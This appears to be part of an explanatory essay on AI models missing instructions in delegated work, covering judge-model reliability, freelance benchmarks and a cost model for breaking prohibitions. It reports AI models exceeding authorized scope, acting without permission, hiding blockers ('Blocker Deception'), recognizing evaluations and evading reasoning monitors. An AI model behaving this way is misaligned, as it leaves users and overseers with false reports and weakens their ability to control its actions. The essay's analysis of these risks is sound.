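A one-point drop, too small for many tests to detect, roughly doubles the number of jobs that go out with a hidden mistake. Good checking greatly reduces that number both before and after the drop. In this example, the worse model with the better check leaves fewer undetected misses than the better model with the worse check.

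A program that counts words should catch far more than 90% of misses, but 90% is probably optimistic for judge models that assess tone or scope. ComplexIF's judges rarely disagreed about a requirement, partly because models met about 90% of the requirements. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the two judges in a pair are about equally strict, those figures imply that when one marks a requirement as missed, the other agrees only about 60% of the time. A company that relies on one judge model may be closer to the last column of the table than to the one before it.

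An overall catch rate also doesn't show which misses get through. If half of all misses are easy to spot, a check that finds all of those and 80% of the others catches 90% in total. The remaining 10% are all hard to spot, such as an outdated price or an address that should not be on the list.

### Whether the model mentions it

A missed constraint is easiest to find when the model reports it. A model that meets 98% of constraints and reports half of its misses leaves the user with as many unreported misses as one that meets 99% and reports none.

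OpenAI's reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest uneven progress on this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what the user had authorized. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases when run without its release safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

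The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and OpenAI shelved it on September 28, before its planned October release. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* that the model had taken actions without the user's permission and had not accurately disclosed what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards on scope, authorization and transparent reporting. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, also described deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

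GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

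A missed instruction can do more harm when the model doesn't disclose it. Suppose a brief requires all figures to come from a particular spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet is missing. If the model stops and reports the problem, the job is unfinished but no harm is done. If it uses similar figures from elsewhere without disclosing the change, the report looks complete and a reader has no reason to check where the numbers came from.

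OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. So the models can often report an obstacle when told to. Users could try ending a brief with a request to list every requirement the output doesn't meet, though the model may miss that request too.

The test results may also be better than the models' ordinary behavior. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz argues that this makes tests more misleading over time, so similar scores mean that developers are losing ground. Reading a model's written reasoning cannot dependably replace an honest report either. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading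 monitors in some tests.

OpenAI has not traced any of these problems to preference tuning. Preference tuning could plausibly contribute, since a judge who can't see that a file was missing may prefer a confident report to one that admits many problems. But a reward for completing tasks could have the same effect without any preference data. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's improvement to changes in several stages, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and a later model could have got worse because of a change in any of them.

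### Freelance projects, where the gains are large

The best argument against worrying about missed constraints is that models have become much better at whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents' work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

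Freelance briefs set out what real clients want, so an agent that ignored much of a brief would rarely match a professional. If preference tuning has weakened constraint following in these models, other improvements have outweighed the loss many times over on this kind of work. That is enough reason for a client to choose this year's model over last year's.

The index score doesn't settle whether preference tuning eroded instruction following, because the score might have been higher without that erosion. The index also rates each project as a whole, much as a preference judgment does. A model's work can miss an instruction in the brief and still be as good as the professional's, which may have missed one too. For someone deciding whether to delegate, the right comparison is between what the model misses and what a person would have missed. The index compares their work on the whole project,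 but not on any particular instruction.

### When a net gain is enough

A better average is enough when missed instructions do little harm and someone looks at the work before it has any effect. A client who commissions ten logo designs and picks one loses little if three of them ignore the color scheme. The same goes for most drafts, and for code that must pass automatic style checks before merging. In these cases, the model that completes more jobs is better, even if it misses more instructions.

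A prohibition can be different, because breaking it may cost far more than completing the job is worth. Let $V$ be the value of an acceptable result and $H$ the harm from breaking the prohibition once. If a new model raises the share of acceptable results by $\Delta s$ and the share of jobs that break the prohibition by $\Delta p$, switching to it pays only if

$$H < V\,\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta p}.$$

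Suppose the old model writes an acceptable email in 60% of jobs and emails a customer who has opted out in 0.1%, while the new model does so in 80% and 0.5%, respectively. If an acceptable email is worth \$100, the new model gains \$20 per job. It also emails opted-out customers in an extra 0.4% of jobs, so the company breaks even if each of those mistakes costs \$5,000 (\$20 divided by 0.004). If the worst outcome is a complaint that costs \$500 to handle, the company should switch. If it is a \$50,000 fine, the extra mistakes cost an average of \$200 per job, which outweighs the \$20 gain. If the company checked addresses before sending and caught nine in ten of these mistakes, the break-even point would rise to \$50,000.

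$\Delta p$ is hard to estimate because rare violations barely show up in tests of ordinary size. If a model breaks a prohibition in none of 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. A result such as GPT-6 Astra's 0% is therefore reassuring about frequent violations, but its value as evidence about rare ones depends on the number of runs. Rare violations still matter to a company that delegates a thousand jobs a day, since a rate of 0.1% means about one violation a day.

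Weighing the harm from a missed constraint against the value of other jobs is sometimes the wrong approach. If the harm falls on someone who gains nothing from the work, such as a patient whose records a model makes public, the value of those jobs doesn't compensate that person. A single ignored prohibition is then decisive, no matter how much the average result has improved.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it handled scope, authorization and reporting. Less than two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, knowing that in two tests the model left out obstacles more often than its predecessor. OpenAI evidently treats some such failures as a reason not to release a model, and others as problems it can reduce with better instructions.

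Someone who delegates work doesn't always have to rely on the model to respect a prohibition. If the model has no access to the mailing system, it can't send an email before the manager approves, however often it misses constraints. A filter can remove customers who have opted out before the model sees the list. These measures work for actions and data, but much less well for prohibitions on content. A permission setting can't stop the model from promising a refund in an email, so somebody still has to read what it writes.
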